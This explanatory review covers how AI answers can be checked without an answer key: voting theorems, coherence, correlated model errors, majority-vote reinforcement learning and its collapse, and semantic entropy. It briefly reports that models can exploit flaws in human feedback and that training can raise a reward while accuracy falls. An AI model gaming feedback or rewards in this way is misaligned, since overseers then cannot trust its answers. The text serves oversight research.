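# Which kinds of question allow AI answers to be checked without an answer key, and why

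## How an answer can be checked when nobody has the answer key

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large sample of human writing. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, much of which relies on people to write good answers for the model to imitate, or to compare two of its answers and mark the better one. People also grade the finished assistant. This works only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. On hard tasks they often can't, and their errors can do more harm than missing data would. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, note that models can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and to exploit the flaws in human feedback.

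Suppose an overseer has ten thousand answers from a model and no answer key. Several methods can help by computing a label-free signal, which is a score of an answer's correctness that needs neither known correct answers nor human judgments of that answer. Researchers test such a signal on questions that do have a key, but they hide the key from the method and use it only to check the method's scores. Known correct answers used this way are called gold labels.

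Every measured success comes from questions that somebody could already answer, but the overseer cares about questions nobody can answer yet. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets also make the methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth tends to be the most prominent feature, right and wrong examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer. Real tasks may have none of these properties.

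### Four signals that need no labels

Self-agreement is how often a model gives the same final answer when asked the same question many times. The replies vary because models pick their words partly at random. If a model answers a word problem 40 times and 34 replies end in "5", its self-agreement is 85%. Free-text answers are harder to count because replies can word the same answer differently, so a measure called semantic entropy first groups the replies that mean the same thing.

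Answers to related questions are logically consistent if they can all be true together. A model that affirms both "Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston" and "Boston gets less rain than Los Angeles" has made at least one mistake, and the overseer can tell this without knowing how much rain either city gets. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and finding no contradiction proves little, because false answers can also be consistent with each other.

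Mutual predictability is how well a language model can predict each label in a set from all the others. For example, suppose each solution in a stack of pupils' work has a tick or a cross. If the marks follow correctness, a model that sees all but one of them can usually guess the missing one, but it can't if the marks are random. However, a stack with a tick on every page is also perfectly predictable, even if some of the solutions are wrong. Wen and colleagues, whose method searches for highly predictable sets of labels, therefore add simple logical constraints, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right.

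A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that computes a truth score from a model's activations rather than its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing text. One common set-up gives the model a claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and compares the activations from the two versions. Some probes are trained on claims already labelled true or false, but others, such as contrast-consistent search, need only the Yes/No pairs.

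### Three kinds of question

How useful these signals are depends a lot on the question. A reasoning question, such as the pencil problem, can be solved in steps, often by more than one route. A recall question, such as one about the year of a treaty or the name of a minor official, has to be answered from memory, and someone who has forgotten the answer can't work it out by reasoning.

Contested questions, on which informed people disagree, can be divided into three kinds. Some concern disputed facts, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in a particular city, where there is a right answer but the evidence is weak. Others concern conventional preferences, where there may be no fact to discover but most people still tend to prefer the same answer. One example, from Wen and colleagues, is which of two replies to a request for a sudoku is more helpful. They used the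 majority view of four human raters as the gold label, so "correct" there means "what most raters prefer". The third kind concerns values, such as whether a parliament ought to spend more on health.

It is unclear whether questions of value have correct answers for a signal to indicate. The same problem arises for human voters, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) distinguishes the kinds of fact that a correct answer can depend on. Whether an argument is valid depends on logical facts. A temperature forecast for 2100 also depends on empirical facts, and a decision about the health budget depends on normative facts as well. Philosophers dispute whether normative facts exist, but the mathematics of voting does not require fully resolving that dispute. It requires only a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote, such as one that a society's members have already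 agreed on. Without such a standard, agreement is not evidence that an answer is correct.

### Why agreement can count as evidence

The oldest result here comes from the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose several people vote on a yes/no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their successes are statistically independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

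If five voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that exactly four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. With twenty-five such voters, this rises to 85%. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. If all five voters read their answers from the same notebook, the majority is right exactly as often as the notebook, and the other four votes don't improve accuracy.

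Most questions have more than two possible answers, so two sources can both be wrong and still disagree, which makes agreement stronger evidence that they are right. Suppose two independent sources are each right half the time. Both are right in a quarter of cases, and both are wrong in another quarter. If errors spread evenly over nine wrong answers, two wrong sources give the same answer only one time in nine. They therefore agree on a wrong answer in 1/36 of all cases and on the right answer in 9/36, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If every error instead falls on one tempting wrong answer, two wrong sources always agree, and agreeing sources are right only 50% of the time, the same as a single source.

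Suppose two independent sources each have a probability r of being right, and two wrong answers have a probability c of matching. If the sources agree, the probability that their answer is right is r² / (r² + c(1 − r)²), which is higher than r only when c is smaller than r / (1 − r). For sources that are right 30% of the time, agreement raises that probability to 62% if errors are spread evenly over nine answers, but lowers it to 16% if all errors fall on the same answer. The sources are independent in both cases and differ only in how their errors are spread.

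Because wrong answers scatter, a model that is usually wrong can also reach the right answer by voting. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Over a hundred samples, the right answer gets about thirty votes and each wrong one about ten, so the right answer almost always wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses the same 30% figure to explain the statistical basis of majority voting. It adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, voting over many samples cuts accuracy on that question from 30% to almost zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that with enough samples the vote converges on the model's most common answer, and that the share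 of questions on which this answer is correct sets a ceiling on accuracy that more sampling cannot raise.

Independence is the premise that fails most often in practice. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same newspaper, and Dietrich and Spiekermann warn against inferring statistical independence from a lack of contact. Dietrich and List make the same point about courtrooms, where every juror sees the same evidence, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Under more realistic premises, the group can do no better than its evidence. If the evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions and a wrong answer on the rest, even an unlimited number of voters will get only 80% right and settle firmly on a false answer to the others. For language models, the obvious counterpart to this shared evidence is their training text.

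### Coherence and truth

Philosophers had much of this argument long before anyone applied it to software. In 1946 C. I. Lewis considered witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, because false witnesses could have told any of a very large number of other stories, so their errors would tend to be scattered. Lewis also held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. He thought that enough agreement between truly independent witnesses would make the story probable even without that initial credibility.

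Lewis was right, at least on the standard reading of independence. Olsson (2003) sketches the proof in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Each independent report multiplies the odds on a claim by the chance of hearing that report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. For a worthless witness this ratio is one, so any number of worthless witnesses leave the odds unchanged. The two-source formula gives the same result. Two people guessing at random among ten options are each right 10% of the time, and when they agree they are still right 10% of the time. Michael Huemer, who had published an early argument against BonJour, later rejected the definitions of independence and worthlessness that the proof depends on. Olsson replies that probability theory uses these definitions everywhere else, which seems fair.

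Even if the sources are independent and individually useful, two theorems show that an overseer can't safely rank sets of answers by coherence and trust the top of the list. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims where the set more likely to be true changes with the reliability of the sources. Whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, some level of reliability makes that ranking wrong. Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 with only two witnesses who assert the same thing. For any measure of coherence that isn't trivially constant, he could choose the prior chance that the witnesses are reliable so that the more coherent case was less probable.

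These theorems rule out a score under which more coherence means more probable truth in every case. Agreement between decent, independent sources still provably raises the probability of what they agree on. Critics have attacked the conditions that the proofs hold fixed, and in Staffan Angere's computer simulations, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability for almost all the established measures. A coherence score can thus be a good rule of thumb, but how good depends on the reliability of the sources, which an overseer without an answer key doesn't know.

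Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from learning theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that when a model improves without labels, the supervision comes from what the model had already learned. Their lower bound on worst-case accuracy is tightest when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that generates the true answers. Coherence therefore relies on those expectations already having some credibility, much as in Lewis's courtroom. They may have little on subjects where most of the writing is mistaken.

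### Errors that point the same way

Everything so far depends on whether errors are shared, meaning that they lean in the same direction. Errors can be shared across sampled answers to one question, across questions, or across models, and a remedy for one kind may not help with the others.

Errors across samples from one model are the simplest case. A model with a stable leaning towards one wrong answer will repeat it however often someone asks, even if the samples don't influence one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far such leanings account for majority votes for a wrong answer. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how likely it was to give each answer to a question, simulated independent draws from those estimates, and compared the agreement among the draws with the agreement among the remaining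 runs. For five models with public weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, though the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the contrast between models may have other causes.

Step-by-step reasoning generally makes models more accurate, but it also makes the distribution of wrong answers more lopsided. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models and found that c, the chance that two wrong answers match, was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. This did less practical harm than the increase suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the outcome.

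Errors across questions arise when a method that labels a whole dataset at once uses the wrong standard. Suppose each problem comes with a remark that some character agrees with a particular solution. A method that should sort solutions into true and false may sort them by the character's opinion instead. The resulting labels are still consistent and predict one another well, so labelling more questions doesn't reveal the error. To avoid this, truth has to be the most salient feature, meaning the most prominent one in the model's representation of the data, or at least the one that the task description picks out. Wen and colleagues give the example of a reader who prefers whichever poem mentions the sun. That preference can't be salient in the data, so no method could recover it from unlabelled poems.

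The natural way to catch one model's errors is to ask a different model, which works only when the two don't make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

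In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the evidence from a panel of models judging which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel that provides more independent evidence can still be less accurate. Eleven judges of mixed strength were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

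The subject matters as well. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, counted how often every model on a panel from different developers gave the same wrong answer, which is the error that no amount of agreement can expose:

| Test | Share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4% |
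| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, ten options) | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that the rate is near zero in mathematics and appreciable in science. The table only partly supports this, because the rate is higher for olympiad mathematics than for graduate science, and the AIME figure comes from sixty problems, too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent. MMLU-Pro's ten-option format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to coincide, can't fully explain its high rate. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, even three mistaken models would all choose the same one only about once in 81 times, so something else must draw them to the same wrong option.

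In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice law question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

### What it takes for a signal to be reliable

Most experiments report a signal's accuracy, or how often it is right, but this doesn't show whether anyone could tell when the signal is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions and found that all eight candidate answers agreed on 55–59% of them, depending on the test. Between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were false, and nothing in the vote distinguished them from the true ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing the model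 retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14–26.5% of the false verdicts and only 3.3–5.5% of the true ones. That helps, but the evidence came from outside the model, and most of the false verdicts remained.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Zhang and colleagues found values between 0.61 and 0.85 for self-agreement, so high agreement is a reason for more confidence in an answer but is far from proof that it is correct.

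Robustness, which means that a signal remains reliable when used as a training target, is harder still to achieve. Rewarding a model for high scores changes the model being scored, whereas only reading the scores does not. A model that answers "7" to every question has perfect self-agreement, and one that marks every claim as true produces perfectly predictable labels. Training can push a model toward such behavior, so that its training score keeps rising while its accuracy falls, a failure known as collapse. The signal's accuracy before training isn't enough to predict whether or how soon collapse will happen.

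## Majority voting as a training reward in mathematics

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) bases the training reward on the majority vote. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, the rule usually compares the final answer with a gold label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gold label with a pseudo-label, a label the model produced itself.

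### From vote to reward

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training uses 32 of these solutions, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. An update to the model's parameters makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model then attempts the questions again, and a new vote produces new pseudo-labels, so the labels can improve as the model does.

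Suppose 20 of the 64 solutions end in 204, 12 end in 197 and the rest are scattered among other answers. Every solution ending in 204 earns a reward of 1, whether or not 204 is correct. If all 64 end in 204, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Zuo and colleagues trained the model separately on each test's questions, without the answers, and scored it on those same questions. AMC, like AIME, is an American school competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a hard subset of GPQA with four options per question. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. The number ending in B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

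| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
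| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The average gain across the six models is 15 points on AIME 2024, 20 on AMC and 24 on MATH-500, but only 2.4 on GPQA-Diamond, where one model got worse. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Five of the six models started within nine points of that, so their votes carried little information. Low starting scores don't fully explain the small gain, because the same models started even lower on AIME 2024 and still improved a great deal.

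The trained model can also beat the vote it learned from. On AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than a 16-sample vote of the untrained model. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with pseudo-labels as with the test's gold labels. Training it on one test also raised its scores on the others, which memorizing answers could not have done.

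Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is odd if difficulty was what held it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word pieces), and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71% of those problems. It may largely have learned to write shorter solutions and state an answer that the program could find. The gains were also generally smaller outside the Qwen family, whose models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

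### Right rewards from wrong labels

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 204 and the vote wrongly picks 197. A solution that answers 55 earns 0, as it would have with the correct label. Only solutions that answer 197 or 204 get the wrong reward.

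If a share w of the solutions match the false label and a share p are correct, the share of rewards that are right on that question is 1 − w − p. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely, and the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average. A four-option test allows only three wrong answers. If 40% of the solutions choose the false label and 30% are correct, only 30% of the rewards are right. This is one plausible reason for the small gains on GPQA-Diamond, and reasoning modes that concentrate wrong answers should make lucky hits less common in mathematics too.

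Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *TR-ICRL*, using a method that does not update the model's parameters. The model first makes several attempts at questions similar to the one it has to answer, and the majority answer to each serves as its label. It then receives messages saying whether each attempt matched the label, and answers the original question with those messages still in its prompt. On AIME 2024, 17% of the labels and 72% of the rewards were correct. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20% and 73%.

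These percentages make the rewards look better than they are. If a model solves 13% of the problems, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, a rule that gave every solution 0 would be right 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. The model of Jiang and colleagues started at 7.9%, so the same rule would be right about 92% of the time, well above the 72% that voting achieved. Deliberately false reward messages also improved their model over the untouched baseline, though less than vote-based messages did, so part of the benefit came from something other than correct feedback. Reward accuracy therefore can't explain why TTRL works, which depends instead on how the relatively few rewards of 1 change the model.

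### Sharpening and collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on TTRL, showed mathematically in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that such rewards sharpen a model's initial preferences. Their analysis uses a common form of reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from earlier behavior. Training to the optimum with the pseudo-label held fixed would multiply the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). These odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model reaches that answer. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three such rounds. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so the rise takes longer.

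Their theorem assumes that the majority answer to the question never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Under these assumptions, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Its solutions still vary, because those that lead to the majority answer keep the relative frequencies they had at the start. Training helps if the initial majority answer was right. If it was wrong, the model goes from giving that wrong answer some of the time to giving it every time.

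If this held for every question in a test, the trained model could be no more accurate than the initial vote. The TTRL results were well above that limit, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. He and colleagues checked the stability assumption in their own experiments, but it can't have held for every question in the earlier TTRL experiments.

As in ordinary voting, sampling more answers would not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that with two possible answers, the chance that the majority vote differs from the model's most common answer falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. But they conclude that if the most common answer is wrong, the error generally can't be identified without outside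 information.

To see what happens over a long run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting rewards matched or beat gold labels on three competition tests. Then accuracy collapsed while the training reward kept rising. The team tried four kinds of setting and five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, and nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the problems.

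How soon training collapsed depended heavily on the model. Under deliberately aggressive settings, seven models took 14 to 195 updates to collapse, defined as fewer than 1% of rewards being right. He and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's initial confidence tracks correctness. Their evidence is indirect, since they use the time to collapse as a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness, then show that models that collapse later also gain more from training with gold labels. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit any other property that makes a model easier to train.

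Majority-vote training can collapse until the model gives the same answer to every question. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed the variety of final answers shrink during training, first to a single answer within each batch of questions and then to the same answer across batches. At that point, agreement was nearly perfect and accuracy was close to zero.

They traced the damage mainly to the few tokens that state the final answer. Those tokens drifted quickly from the original model's behavior, while the reasoning before them changed much more slowly. When updates skipped the answer tokens and changed only the reasoning, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data. Applying a quarter of the usual update to the answer tokens was also safe, but applying half led to a gradual decline, and applying three quarters led to rapid collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B,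 the full method, which also refined the reward, averaged 43.3% across nine tests, compared with 43.9% for gold-label training and 41.4% for ordinary majority voting.

The 41.4% makes ordinary voting look better than it is, because Ye and colleagues used a labelled validation set to pick its best point before collapse. An overseer without labels couldn't do this and would see only a rising reward. Counting the distinct answers in each batch would give some warning when they all become the same, but a model can also fail while its answers remain varied.

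### Why more problems can be worse

Training became less stable with more problems, whereas more data usually makes it more stable. He and colleagues trained the model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each time. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In one run, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers used as labels was correct, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC problems outside the training set.

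The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why the number of problems should matter. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that they interact through a shared tendency, such as a general preference for one answer. In his simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and problem i has a score

z_i = u_i + λv.

A higher score makes the answer + more likely. The term u_i is specific to problem i, v is the shared tendency, and λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. If p is the probability of + and the vote uses three samples, the average training push on the score is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Training therefore pushes each problem's score toward the answer the model already gives more often on that problem.

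Suppose half the problems favor + and half favor −, so that their pushes on v cancel. A chance shift toward + moves p further from 50% on the problems that favor + and closer to 50% on the others. While p is between about 21% and 79%, a problem's push gets stronger as p moves away from 50%, so the problems that favor + now push harder and the shift grows. Once p is outside that range on most problems, the push weakens as p moves further from 50%, and any further shifts shrink.

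The model therefore collapses if the shared tendency takes over before the individual problems settle. With N problems, each problem's own term receives only 1/N of the training signal, so problems take longer to settle as N grows. The shared tendency receives signal from all of them and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so a larger training set gives it more time to take over. Ding calculates that the critical number of problems is roughly inversely proportional to λ² and is higher for models that start out more confident. In one simulation the threshold was about 536 problems. Its closeness to the range between 128 and 512 means little, because Ding chose λ for the simulation and did not measure it in a language model.

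He also tested the idea on a small neural network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version whose design ruled out any shared preference for one answer never collapsed, and putting a strong shared preference back made nearly every run collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only on a toy task. Forecasts based on the network before reinforcement learning ranked the runs by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but they were correct no more often than a rule that always forecasts collapse.

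Ding then added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it began following another shared pattern that was also unrelated to the task. A balanced mix of answers therefore doesn't show that training is going well.

### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also focus on what questions share, but they use it to explain why voting works. Each update combines a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, with 16 solutions to each, and all of them change the same parameters. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question and mainly affects the combined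 update.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions the team analyzed. They estimated that the combined update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those 76 questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the false labels.

An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and can be pictured as an arrow. Wilson and colleagues split the arrow from majority voting, G_vote, by comparing it with the arrow that gold labels would have produced, G_gold:

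G_vote = (1 − b) G_gold + E,

where E is at right angles to G_gold. The number b is shrinkage, the part of the gold update that voting fails to deliver, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. E is misdirection, which moves the model somewhere the gold labels would not have. Only misdirection changes where the update points.

Their main proposition concerns the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, R = |E| / |G_gold|. Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with wrong majorities. Let s_e and s_g be the typical lengths of the sideways error and the gold contribution from a single question. Finally, let ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors, and the gold contributions, point the same way across questions, with zero meaning no shared direction. Then

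R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is zero and R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. This is because the errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, while the sum of gold contributions that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to their number. If the errors do share a direction, R can't fall below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), no matter how large the batch is.

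For example, suppose that in every case half the labels are wrong, errors and gold contributions are equally long, ρ_g is 0.02 and there is no shrinkage. If the errors are unshared, the update is about 16 degrees away from the gold update with a batch of 256 and under 6 degrees away with a batch of 2,560. If the errors are shared, with ρ_e also 0.02, the gap is about 28 degrees with the smaller batch and 27 with the larger.

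Wilson and colleagues then compared the updates in five models by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two gold updates from different questions don't match perfectly either, so their cosine is the fair standard of comparison. The last column estimates the cosine for a very large batch, correcting for the noise from a limited set of questions.

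| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Sampling error can push estimates above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. The result is most precise for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the smaller Llama model, the interval is wide enough to include a gap of about 23 degrees.

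The comparison leaves out questions where every solution received the same gold reward, because gold labels produce no update for them. The model never solved some of these questions, and a vote can still reward a wrong answer to them. Including them for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine almost unchanged at 0.985, but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. In a batch of ordinary size, voting therefore adds substantial movement that gold labels would not.

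A further experiment tested whether the pattern of reward errors matters as well as their number. Using the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the team flipped about 30% of the gold rewards at random, and the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. They then flipped about the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Flipping only 20% by this rule still reduced the cosine to 0.29. The random flips preserved the update's direction but not its size, since flipping 30% of rewards at random shrinks the expected update to 40% of its original size.

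Real majority votes behaved like the random flips. They gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these solutions, with a corrected cosine of 0.997. Their errors on different questions were about as unrelated as those of a purely random reward.

### Where the two accounts meet

The accounts conflict over what happens when the majority answer to a question is wrong. Under the sharpening theorem, the model grows more certain of its mistake. Wilson and colleagues studied 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority. After 20 updates on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. A theory that treats each question in isolation can't explain that improvement. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 mostly mislabelled problems also improved results on other problems.

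The same run nevertheless shows sharpening, in that training with votes mostly taught the model to give on its first try an answer it would already have reached by vote. Across MATH-500, this training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from gold labels. It raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for gold labels.

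Both accounts can therefore be right about different stages of training. The batch measurements cover at most 20 updates, while collapse in the long runs took hundreds or, with the best settings, about 1,000. Wilson and colleagues concede that the agreement they found holds at each measured point but doesn't guarantee that two runs end in the same place. Gold-label training finished ahead, with a 64-sample vote accuracy of 84.5% against 77.2%. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap at an earlier checkpoint, so misdirection within single updates is unlikely to be the cause. Over nine updates, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which suggests that they already tended slightly in the same direction.

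If that shared part keeps growing, a training run can begin with the improvement Wilson and colleagues describe and end in the collapse He and colleagues describe. A model that answers every question the same way is the extreme case of errors shared across questions, and Ding offers a mechanism by which small random tilts could produce such a model. Nobody has yet tracked the direction of a language model's errors from early improvement to collapse, so this link remains a hypothesis.

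In an experiment with three Qwen3 models, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that pseudo-labels became less accurate before performance fell, and that removing all the wrong ones stabilized training. This is consistent with the simpler view that wrong labels cause collapse, but it removes scattered and shared errors together, so it can't show which kind did the damage. In another test, with enough gold labels to correct only some of the mistakes, correcting those that most distorted the rewards worked best. Random selection and the other strategies they tried still ended in collapse, so the number of wrong labels was evidently not all that mattered.

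The accounts also differ on repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until errors on them accumulate. But in experiments by He and colleagues, a model that trained on each of 32 problems 600 times remained stable, while one that trained on each of 512 problems fewer than 40 times collapsed. Ding's race explains this better, because the answers to a small set of problems settle before a shared tendency has time to grow.

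Wilson and colleagues used a single model for all their training runs and took all their measurements in mathematics. They predict that gold labels will have the largest advantage in subjects with widespread misconceptions, where the same mistake recurs across many questions, but they did not test this.

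## Repeated sampling as a detector of wrong answers in factual and science questions

An overseer can ask a model the same question several times, accept the answer if it is the same every time, and otherwise refer the question to a person or a search engine. Unlike training on majority votes, which tends to end in collapse over long runs, this does not change the model. It works to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones, which depends on where the errors come from and how many wrong answers the question allows.

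### Semantic entropy

When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one try and wrongly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them.

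To find them, the model first answers the same question several times, usually ten. A language model or a smaller specialized tool then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread:

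H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. This is the simpler version of the method. The full version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

If a model is asked ten times who founded a certain town, and it names one person five times, another three times and a third twice, H is 1.03. If all ten answers name the same person, H is 0 however they are worded, and if they name ten different people, H is 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers naming the same person would also give an H of 2.30, so H would not distinguish consistent answers from inconsistent ones.

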